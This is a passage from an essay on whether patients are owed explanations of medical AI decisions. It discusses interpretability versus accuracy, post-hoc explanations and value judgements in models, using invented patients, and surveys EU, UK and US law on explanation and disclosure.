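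Scale is a better reason for a stricter standard. Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence*, warn that a flaw in an automated system may endanger more patients than one doctor's misdiagnosis, because the system repeats it. A surgeon who underrates older patients affects only the patients she sees, while a model with the same fault could affect patients at every hospital that buys it. That risk justifies more testing and closer inspection of models before anyone uses them, but it does not obviously justify an individual explanation for each patient.

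### Do interpretable models have to be less accurate?

Zhang and Zhang report a consensus among computer scientists that the best-performing models tend to be the least transparent. If so, requiring interpretable models would lead to more deaths. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, disputes this. She argues that interpretable models often perform just as well, so developers should use them for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes after the fact. Buijsman cites several studies that found no clear trade-off between performance and transparency.

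Whether a simple model can match a black box depends largely on the data. A patient's age, blood pressure and test results each mean something individually, so a short formula can often capture most of the information in them. A scan is made up of a huge number of pixels, none of which means anything alone. Babic and colleagues favour interpretable models where developers can build them, but say that for images and free text an equally good simple model may be hard to find or may not exist. A ban on black boxes would therefore reduce accuracy most in reading scans and least in predicting survival from a list of facts, as PREDICT Breast does.

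Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard argue in *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* that interpretability can be worth having even at some cost in accuracy, because clinicians may prefer interpretable systems. An accurate model helps nobody if doctors ignore it. Suppose doctors alone are right 80% of the time, a black box 92% and an interpretable model 88%. If doctors follow the black box in half of cases and the interpretable model in nine out of ten, and are equally accurate in the cases they decide themselves, then:

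- with the black box: (0.5 × 92) + (0.5 × 80) = 86% of decisions are right
- with the interpretable model: (0.9 × 88) + (0.1 × 80) = 87.2% are right.

The figures are invented, and a small change would reverse the result. If doctors followed the black box in 70% of cases because of good trial results, it would do better, at 88.4%. The argument is a reason to find out how doctors use each model, but it does not show that patients are entitled to an interpretable model.

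If the only good model is a black box, a hospital can add post-hoc explanations. Besides LIME, a common choice is SHAP, which divides a prediction among the patient's attributes. It works out how much each one adds when it comes into the calculation at different points, and takes the average. Suppose a model starts from an average risk of 20% and gives a particular patient 60%:

| Order | Added by weight loss | Added by age |
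|---|---|---|
| Weight loss first | 30 points | 10 points |
| Age first | 20 points | 20 points |
| **Average** | **25 points** | **15 points** |

The two averages add up to the 40 points that need explaining, but a doctor who learns that age contributed 15 of them still does not know whether age should count that much. Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues, whom *Owning Decisions* (Zeiser, 2024) quotes, make a similar objection to heat maps. They argue that users need to know whether the highlighted area was a reasonable basis for the model's output. Babic and colleagues add that people who later discover an explanation was inaccurate may lose confidence in the whole system. If a guideline accepted any post-hoc explanation as proof of explicability, hospitals could comply without anyone understanding their models better.

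### Challenging a decision

Some arguments for explicability do not depend on explanations leading to better results. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh derives a right to explanation from people's interest in speaking up for themselves. As Buijsman describes her argument, people need to know the rules to pursue their goals, and they need to know what happened so that they can get mistakes corrected. Sarah Meredith wanted an explanation of her liver score for both reasons.

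Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm list four things that patients should be able to contest: the data a system used, its possible biases, its performance and its role in the decision. A man whose doctor recommends palliative care on the advice of a model could ask these questions:

- Did the model have my latest test results?
- Has anyone checked whether it works less well for people like me?
- How often is it wrong?
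- Did you make this decision, or did you pass on what the software recommended?

The hospital could answer all four without tracing a path through the model's parameters. Buijsman replies that patients may also want to dispute the reasoning. The man may agree with every fact and still think the conclusion does not follow. To argue that, he has to know how the facts led to the conclusion.

*Explanation and the Right to Explanation* takes the opposing view that people want something from these explanations that is difficult or impossible to get from an automated system. It recommends judging such systems by their outcomes. Evidence about outcomes would help a patient group show that a model treats older people badly, but it would not tell an individual patient whether the model was wrong about him. He could get further by asking a doctor to decide again and give her own reasons, which he could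 dispute even if the model relied on different factors. A right to a fresh decision would help him only if the doctor did not defer to the model.

### Whose decision is it?

Zeiser thinks the usual debate about responsibility focuses too much on who is to blame when something goes wrong. He also asks whose decision it was. For him, a decision belongs to someone if it reflects her own value judgements. A doctor who follows a model without knowing which value judgements are built into it may be liable for the result, but the decision is only partly hers.

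Zeiser cites a system that learned from earlier doctors' treatment decisions for breast cancer. It gives the probability that doctors would choose each possible treatment, and the current doctor can read these figures as recommendations. The earlier doctors had to weigh nausea against survival and cost against benefit, but the current doctor can't tell from the probabilities how they did so. He argues that even if she happened to share their priorities, she could not claim the decision as her own, because she never had the chance to endorse those priorities.

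Doctors already depend on other people's value judgements when they follow guidelines or rely on published trials, and Zeiser accepts that nobody could avoid this entirely. But doctors can read the 3% and 5% thresholds in the Cambridge rule for chemotherapy and disagree with them. A black-box model trained on the decisions of doctors who followed that rule might reproduce the thresholds without displaying them.

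Zeiser considers three remedies: developers could make a system's values clear enough for doctors to endorse or reject, let doctors adjust those values, or build systems that supply information and leave the choice to people. He warns that the third would still involve value judgements, because developers decide what to measure and which errors to tolerate. Only the first resembles an explanation, and LIME or SHAP would not provide it, because they show which facts changed the output, not which values it reflects. The argument also applies to patients, who have a stronger claim than their doctors to own decisions about their treatment.

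### Reading a scan

The case for relying on tested accuracy is strongest when a model answers a question of fact. If software flags a possible cancer on a woman's mammogram, for example, a biopsy can usually show whether she has it. Researchers can count how many cancers the software finds and how many false alarms it raises.

Buijsman describes a Swedish screening trial in which one radiologist and one AI system read each mammogram independently. If either flagged a possible cancer, the woman went for more tests. This took less work than the standard reading by two radiologists and found more cancers. A woman whom only the software had flagged could learn that its warnings were worth following up, but not why it had flagged her. She would still get a proper explanation of any diagnosis from the later tests. Most of the jurors in Manchester and Coventry would probably have accepted this,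 since they preferred accuracy to explanation for diagnosing strokes.

*Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* argues that doctors need explanations to judge an output for themselves, especially when they disagree with it. The Swedish arrangement avoids much of that problem because neither reader can overrule the other. A disagreement leads to another test, which is safer than asking a radiologist to guess from a heat map whether the software is right.

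Clinical software still has to be accurate for the patient in question. Robbins gives classifying moles as an example of a task that needs no explanation, and he notes that the software performs worse on dark skin. He is right that explaining individual results would not fix this. The developers would have to test the software on people with dark skin and improve it. Robbins sees little at stake when the software labels a mole malignant, because the patient then has a biopsy. He does not discuss the opposite error, in which the software labels a melanoma harmless and the patient may not get a biopsy.

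Even here, setting the threshold for flagging a scan depends on values. No accuracy figure could show whether it should suit Maria, who dreads a missed cancer, or Joan, who dreads another needless biopsy. Patients can reasonably ask the screening service to publish the threshold and the reasons for it, even if nobody can explain how the software reads a scan.

### Choosing between surgery and palliative care

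Frank, an invented patient of 79, has a bowel tumour. His surgeon could remove it, or he could have palliative care. The hospital wants a model to recommend one or the other, and it wants the model to be accurate. Before anyone can measure that, the developers have to decide what counts as a correct recommendation. All these figures are invented too:

| Standard | Surgery | Palliative care | "Correct" answer for Frank |
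|---|---|---|---|
| Longest average survival | 20 months | 12 months | Surgery |
| Most quality-adjusted survival | 20 × 0.5 = 10.0 months | 12 × 0.9 = 10.8 months | Palliative care |
| What surgeons chose for similar patients | 70% | 30% | Surgery |
| Lowest chance of dying in hospital within a month | 10% | 2% | Palliative care |

One company could build a model that met the first standard 95% of the time, and another could build one that met the second just as often. Both could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy, and they would give Frank opposite advice. No further testing would show which was right, because the companies disagree about what to aim for. Durán and Jongsma's example of a model that sets chemotherapy doses has the same problem. They say a doctor can trust that a dose is right if the model is reliable, but the right dose depends partly on how much sickness the patient will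 accept for a better chance against the cancer.

Someone who relies on tested accuracy could try to include patients' values in the test. Researchers could give a value-flexible model the stated priorities of 1,000 patients and check how often its advice matched what those patients chose after a long discussion with a doctor. That would be a much better test than counting survivors. But Frank would learn from a good score only that the model's advice usually suits people, so he would be in the same position as Alice when Bob cited the studies.

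Frank also has less reason to settle for an average than the woman with the mammogram. She has to trust somebody because she cannot tell from the image whether she has cancer, but Frank can choose between surgery and palliative care himself if he has accurate predictions, as Alice could with her list of options. The case for relying on tested accuracy applies to those predictions, but not to a recommendation to have surgery based on them, because that depends on what he cares about.

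For a recommendation like Frank's, the useful requirement is that the hospital disclose what the model is designed to achieve and that someone be able to justify the treatment to him. An interpretable model would help the hospital's experts check the predictions. It might lose little accuracy, because Frank's data would mostly be a list of facts such as his age and heart function.

Buijsman reaches a similar position. He wants people to be able to explain decisions, even if they can't explain the AI that helped, so he would avoid systems whose output is much the same as the final decision. He prefers designs like one for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best narrow them down, and the doctor makes the diagnosis from test results she understands. For Frank, software could suggest a heart scan before anyone discussed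 an operation, and his surgeon could explain her advice using the result and what he had told her.

In another of Buijsman's examples, a health insurer lets software approve straightforward claims and sends the rest to employees, who decide without AI. Every refusal therefore comes from a person who can explain it, and customers have no reason to contest an approval. Frank's hospital could not divide its work that way, because surgery and palliative care both have serious drawbacks and he might want to contest either one.

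## What the law entitles patients to be told

Frank's hospital was willing to give him either treatment, but Nora, an invented patient of 62, wants an operation that her hospital will not offer. She has a narrowed heart valve and gets out of breath on the stairs. Using facts from her medical record, such as her age, her kidney function and an earlier stroke, the hospital's software estimates that she has a 12% chance of dying within 30 days of a valve replacement. The hospital has set the software to advise against surgery when the risk is above 10%, and her surgeon follows that advice. Nobody has asked Nora what risk she would accept. She would accept 12% for a good chance of walking to the shops again.

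She might want to know that AI was involved, how the software works, why it arrived at 12%, or why going without surgery is right for her. She might also want to know that the hospital chose the 10% limit and decided to count deaths in the first month but not breathlessness. Her legal right to be told each of these things depends on where she lives and, in the European Union, on what kind of organisation used the software.

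### European data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that computers make without human involvement. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are narrow for decisions that use health data, and the hospital would need Nora's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. If it makes such a decision, Article 15 lets her ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

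The EU's Court of Justice ruled on what that phrase requires after an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month phone contract. The operator had relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-scoring firm, which rated the customer's credit as too poor. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the firm must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. It may be appropriate for the firm to say how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because it would not be a concise or intelligible explanation.

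A hospital that followed this ruling might tell Nora that her kidney function raised the estimate most, and that with healthy kidneys her risk would have been 8% and the software would not have advised against surgery. She would then know roughly how the software works and why it gave her this result. The words "actually applied" also suggest that the explanation has to be faithful to the procedure the hospital used. A paragraph that a language model wrote afterwards to defend the 12% would not describe that procedure. The press release does not discuss such explanations, but a hospital that relied on one would be taking a legal risk.

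If the software's manufacturer objects that the details are a trade secret, the ruling requires whoever is responsible for the data to show the disputed information to the data protection regulator or a court, which then decides how much of it Nora can see. National law cannot automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved.

Nora's main difficulty is the word "solely", because her surgeon made the final decision. An earlier ruling about the German credit agency SCHUFA gives her an argument. Arthur Cox reports that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to give someone a contract. Nora could say that her surgeon drew strongly on the 12% estimate. If he had examined her, considered it and reached his own view, she would probably lose.

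So Nora's right to an explanation of the software weakens as the surgeon considers her case more carefully. This makes some sense, because a surgeon who has thought about the case can give his own reasons. But the software could still have misled him, as biased predictions misled many clinicians in the Michigan experiment. Whatever the surgeon did, Nora can ask for a copy of her personal data, which should include the estimate and the facts used to produce it.

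These rules may change, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR, including its article on automated decisions. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the Parliament and the member states' governments were still negotiating the GDPR changes when separate amendments to the AI Act took effect in July 2026.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

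The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, includes a right to explanation that applies even when the decision is not fully automated. The European Commission's *Article 86*, a consolidated text of the provision, covers decisions that an organisation bases on a high-risk system's output. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

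That would suit Nora well, but the right covers only the systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which sets out high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. Software that helps doctors choose treatments is normally a medical device. The Act also treats many such devices as high-risk, but through a list of product safety laws in Annex I. Article 86 does not mention Annex I, so the right covers a medical device only if its use also appears in Annex III.

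Some decisions about access to care do appear there. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* lists the relevant uses, which include public authorities' decisions on eligibility for healthcare, the pricing of health insurance and emergency triage. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives examples:

| What the software does | In Annex III? |
|---|---|
| Helps decide whether an application for healthcare needs an in-depth examination | Yes |
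| Invites people to mammograms on behalf of a public authority and checks their eligibility | Yes |
| Ranks patients in an emergency department without assessing them clinically | Yes |
| Predicts medical costs to set health insurance premiums | Yes |
| Handles claims on a health insurance policy | No |
| Summarises medical reports for an official who grants or denies healthcare benefits | Yes, but exempt from the high-risk rules if the official reviews the relevant information |

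Article 86 would therefore entitle Nora to ask for an explanation if a public health fund had used AI to assess her application for the operation. She would have no such right if her surgeon had used AI to turn her down or a private insurer's software had rejected her claim, even though the effect on her would be the same in all three cases.

The last row shows another gap. A summary that left out how active Nora was before her valve narrowed could decide her case, yet the official would not have to explain the AI's part in the decision. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and public values, warns that organisations may use such exemptions to avoid the high-risk label and the duty to explain that comes with it.

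### Which European duties have started

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of the duties on high-risk AI shortly before they were due to begin. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Those products include medical devices, as the National Law Review notes.

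Two of the postponed duties concern information. Manufacturers will have to give hospitals instructions that cover a system's purpose, accuracy and known risks. Organisations that use Annex III systems to make or help make decisions about people will have to tell those people that a system is being used. The second duty, like Article 86, does not cover software that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

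ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* gives 2 August 2026 as the Act's general starting date and delays only three sections of its third chapter. Article 86 is in the ninth chapter, so it has formally applied since that date. But one of the delayed sections contains the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A public health fund could argue that until December 2027 it has no high-risk systems to explain, and an applicant could reply that Article 86 depends only on the list in Annex III.

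One transparency duty is clearly in force. Since 2 August 2026, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), people have had a right to know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, whether or not it is high-risk. That right would cover a hospital chatbot that answered Nora's questions, but not software that only her surgeon saw.

The AI Act's duties on medical devices may be reduced before they take effect. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a revision of the EU's device laws that would move devices to a different section of the Act's Annex I. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains that the Act's high-risk requirements would then no longer apply to devices unless the Commission restored specific ones. The July 2026 amendment did not move them. Team-NB's *Artificial intelligence council parliament agree to simplify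 and streamline rules*, a statement from the association of bodies that certify devices, confirms that the Act's requirements still apply to devices directly. But the amendment lets the Commission limit particular duties where product law already gives equal protection.

Taylor Wessing expects the revision of the device laws to settle how the two sets of rules fit together (*Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, 2026). RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee has largely kept the Commission's proposal. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (25 November 2026) reported that the full Parliament would vote in December. Nora never had a right to an explanation under Article 86, so moving devices would not take one away. But it could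 reduce what her hospital learns from the manufacturer, and therefore what her surgeon can tell her.

### The United Kingdom

If Nora lives in Leeds, the EU's AI Act does not help her, and the United Kingdom has no equivalent. The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten the part on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data protection changes took effect in February 2026, defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The hospital would have to give Nora information about any significant decision made this way, and let her comment on it, contest it and ask for a person to intervene. Strict limits remain on automated decisions that use health data. British judges may take account of the Dun & Bradstreet ruling but do not have to follow it.

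The surgeon's involvement is likely to defeat her claim here too, so she would probably have to rely on the law of consent. The leading case is *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2015. Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, faced a 9% to 10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her doctor did not mention the risk because she thought many women would then ask for a caesarean section, which she believed was not in their interests. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities.

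The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about the material risks of a recommended treatment and about any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think it significant. It is also material if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would. The second part of the test makes the patient's own values legally relevant. A doctor who knew that Alice wanted to live until her granddaughter's birth would have to tell her how likely she was to do so with each treatment.

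If an AI estimates the chance of a serious complication, the doctor has to tell the patient about the risk because it matters to her, wherever the estimate came from. *Montgomery* does not clearly require the doctor to mention the AI. But a patient could argue that the doctor should tell her if the software had performed badly in people like her, because that would affect how far she could trust the estimate.

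A later case, *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), is less helpful to a patient whose doctor has refused treatment. The Supreme Court held that doctors need to discuss only the alternatives they judge reasonable, as long as a responsible body of medical opinion supports that judgement. In the court's example, a doctor who considers four of ten possible treatments reasonable may leave out the other six. If Nora's surgeon thinks a 12% risk makes the operation unreasonable, and other responsible surgeons agree, he has probably met his legal duty.

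This could make a model's threshold part of the law without anyone noticing. If most heart surgeons used the same software with the same 10% limit, their practice would be evidence of responsible medical opinion. A court would then judge Nora's surgeon partly by a standard the software had helped set.

The 2020 guidance on consent from the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, offers Nora more. If a patient asks for a treatment that her doctor thinks would not serve her needs, it advises him to explore why she wants it. If he still refuses, he should explain his reasons and her other options, including a second opinion. Nora would then have a chance to mention the shops. Her surgeon would have to justify the refusal in her own case, and "the software advised against it" would be a poor justification.

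### Consent in the United States

The American counterpart to *Montgomery* is *Canterbury v. Spence*, a 1972 decision by a federal appeals court in Washington. A surgeon had operated on 19-year-old Jerry Canterbury's back without mentioning a 1% risk of paralysis. Canterbury fell from his hospital bed after the operation and became paralysed. The court held that a doctor must disclose whatever a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant in deciding about the treatment. About half the states follow that approach, while most of the others require doctors to disclose what a reasonable doctor would.

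In *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose*, a note in the Michigan Law Review, Rodriguez (2026) argues that the use of AI can itself be a material fact under *Canterbury*. Rodriguez imagines a woman whose trusted doctor tells her that an MRI scan shows no tumour. Weeks later she learns that an algorithm ruled out the cancer. If the algorithm had been wrong, nobody could have explained why, and the law did not require anyone to tell her that it was used.

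Courts already treat a change in who makes a medical judgement as relevant to a patient's autonomy, such as when another surgeon takes over, a trainee takes part or the hospital sends a scan elsewhere to be read. Rodriguez thinks the same principle covers software that shapes a diagnosis. The proposed Algorithmic Disclosure Rule would require a doctor to acknowledge AI once it moves beyond being a background tool and takes a meaningful part in the judgement. It would not require a technical explanation, give patients a veto over AI or guarantee them care without it.

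The law professor I. Glenn Cohen had reached a different view of existing law in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2020), concluding that courts would generally not hold doctors liable for failing to mention AI that had helped them form a recommendation. His possible exceptions include cases where the patient asks, where the AI has an outsized role in the decision, and where the hospital uses it to save money instead of improving the patient's health. Under the last exception, which concerns a value built into the model, a patient would have a stronger claim to be told about software the hospital chose for its savings than about software it chose for accuracy.

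Disclosure also faces practical objections. Doctors do not list the textbooks, colleagues and risk calculators behind their advice, and few patients would want them to. If Nora read a notice that "AI contributed to your assessment", she still would not know whether the software was reliable or what it was designed to achieve. If most assessments involved AI, she would see the notice so often that she would probably stop reading it. It would also be hard to decide when software has become a "meaningful participant". Nora's surgeon, for example, might say that he doubted she was fit for surgery before he saw the 12%.

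Those objections show that disclosure is not enough, but it may still be necessary. Nora cannot ask why the software gave her 12% if she does not know it exists. Sarah Meredith could not ask about the algorithm that would affect her place on the liver transplant list until she learned of it by accident. The notice would help patients more if it came with the refusal and named the software than if it were a line on an admission form.

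Nora would have trouble suing under *Canterbury* even if a court accepted Rodriguez's argument. Consent cases usually concern a treatment the patient received but might have declined. She would have to show that the missing information led to an injury and that a reasonable person who knew it would have chosen differently. Her surgeon did not offer her a choice, so her better claim might be that the surgeon's refusal was negligent.

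### What American clinicians can find out

American product rules give information mostly to regulators and clinicians. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including many kinds of software. Congress exempted some decision-support software in 2016 if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or guidelines.
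- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not have to rely primarily on them.

The fourth condition is a legal version of explicability, but it only governs exemption from device regulation. Black-box software can still reach the market as a device if its manufacturer satisfies the FDA that it is safe and effective. The first condition excludes the image-reading systems that Rodriguez discusses from the exemption, however well their outputs can be explained. Software that advises patients directly is not eligible either.

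For software like Nora's, FDA guidance recommends telling clinicians in plain language how the algorithm works, what data its developers used and how well it did in testing. A screen that showed only "12%, surgery not advised" would probably not meet that recommendation. One that listed the facts behind the figure, the patients it came from and the evidence for the 10% limit would be much more likely to meet it. The agency revised the guidance in January 2026 and now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

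Because of that change, it matters who decides that only one option is appropriate. For Nora, avoiding surgery is the only appropriate option if the aim is to minimise deaths within a month, but two options are appropriate if breathlessness counts too. The independent-review test also assumes that clinicians will notice when a recommendation is wrong if they can see the basis for it, but the experiments with heat maps and written explanations give limited support for this assumption.

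A second, more specific federal rule has required developers of certified electronic health records since January 2025 to show users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply. These include the tool's output, its intended patients and users, who funded its development, whether it uses attributes such as race or age, what the developer did to make it fair, and how well it performed on outside data. A surgeon who looked this up could learn that Nora's software predicts only death within 30 days, but he would not learn why the developers chose that outcome. The list might not include the 10% limit if the hospital had set it.

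In December 2025, the federal office that wrote the rule proposed dropping these requirements as part of a wider effort to reduce the burden on developers. Patients would lose no direct right, because the rule never gave them the list. But a surgeon who wanted to answer Nora's questions would depend on whatever the developer chose to publish.

### State laws and insurers' refusals

Some states require practitioners to tell patients about their use of AI. A Texas law in force since September 2025 lets practitioners use AI to recommend a diagnosis or treatment from a patient's records, but they must review its output and tell their patients that they use it. Under this law, Nora's surgeon would have to tell her about the software, but he would not have to say what it had concluded or how.

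A California law that took effect in January 2025 requires messages that generative AI writes about a patient's health to include a notice that AI wrote them and instructions for reaching a human. The notice isn't required if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. So if AI wrote the letter refusing Nora surgery and her surgeon checked it before sending it, the law wouldn't require the letter to include the notice.

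American patients have a stronger right when an insurer refuses to pay. Under a long-standing Labor Department rule, most employer health plans that reject a treatment as medically unnecessary must explain the clinical judgement behind the decision and how it applies to the patient, or offer to do so free of charge. If the plan relied on an internal rule, guideline or similar criterion, the patient can get a copy. Nora could use this rule to get the 10% limit and reasons specific to her case. It is less clear what the plan would have to disclose if it had used a black box with no written criterion to reject her claim.

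The rule has nothing to do with AI in particular, yet it gives her more than most of the rules that do.

### Whether anyone must disclose the values

For each rule, the table lists who receives information, what that information covers and how much it would reveal about the value judgements in Nora's software.

| Rule | Who is told | What they are told | What it would reveal about values |
|---|---|---|---|
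| GDPR, after Dun & Bradstreet | The patient, if the decision is solely automated | How the software works and why it gave this result | Probably the 10% limit |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The patient, for Annex III systems | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Possibly the limit |
| AI Act, duties on device manufacturers (from August 2028) | Hospitals and regulators | How the software works in general | Its purpose |
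| UK rules on automated decisions | The patient, if no person is meaningfully involved | Information about the decision | Unclear |
| *Montgomery* and *Canterbury* | The patient | Risks and alternatives, which are part of a justification | Nothing directly |
| General Medical Council guidance | The patient | A justification for refusing treatment | Whatever the doctor's reasons include |
| Rodriguez's proposed rule | The patient | That AI took part | Nothing |
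| FDA independent-review test | The clinician | How the software works and the basis for this result | Possibly the limit |
| Federal list of 31 facts | The clinician and other users | How the software works in general | The outcome and the attributes |
| Texas law | The patient | That the practitioner uses AI | Nothing |
| Employer health plan rule | The patient | Clinical reasons and any written criterion | The limit |

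Several of these rules could uncover a value judgement, but none requires the hospital or the developer to identify it as one and defend it. Nora might learn that the limit is 10% and take it for a medical fact, without knowing that another hospital could have chosen 15%. The American ban on discriminatory decision tools requires hospitals to look for bias but not to tell patients what they find. The proposed labels for a model's values are voluntary, and the appeals process for liver patients is still a recommendation.

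Thomas Ploug, Søren Holm and three colleagues argued in 2025 that the EU's approach, which sorts AI systems by risk, protects patients as a group better than as individuals. Khusainov's *Patients need rights when AI is used in medicine* (2026), an article in Russian about their paper, lists the rights they propose. Patients could ask for an explanation of an AI's output, give or withdraw consent to its use, and get a second opinion. They could also refuse diagnosis or screening based on publicly available data used without their consent.

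Withdrawing consent would not get Nora her operation, because the surgeon could still refuse to operate without using the software. An explanation would tell her about her kidneys, but a second opinion might change the decision if the next hospital did not use the same software with the same limit and its surgeon asked her how much risk she would accept.
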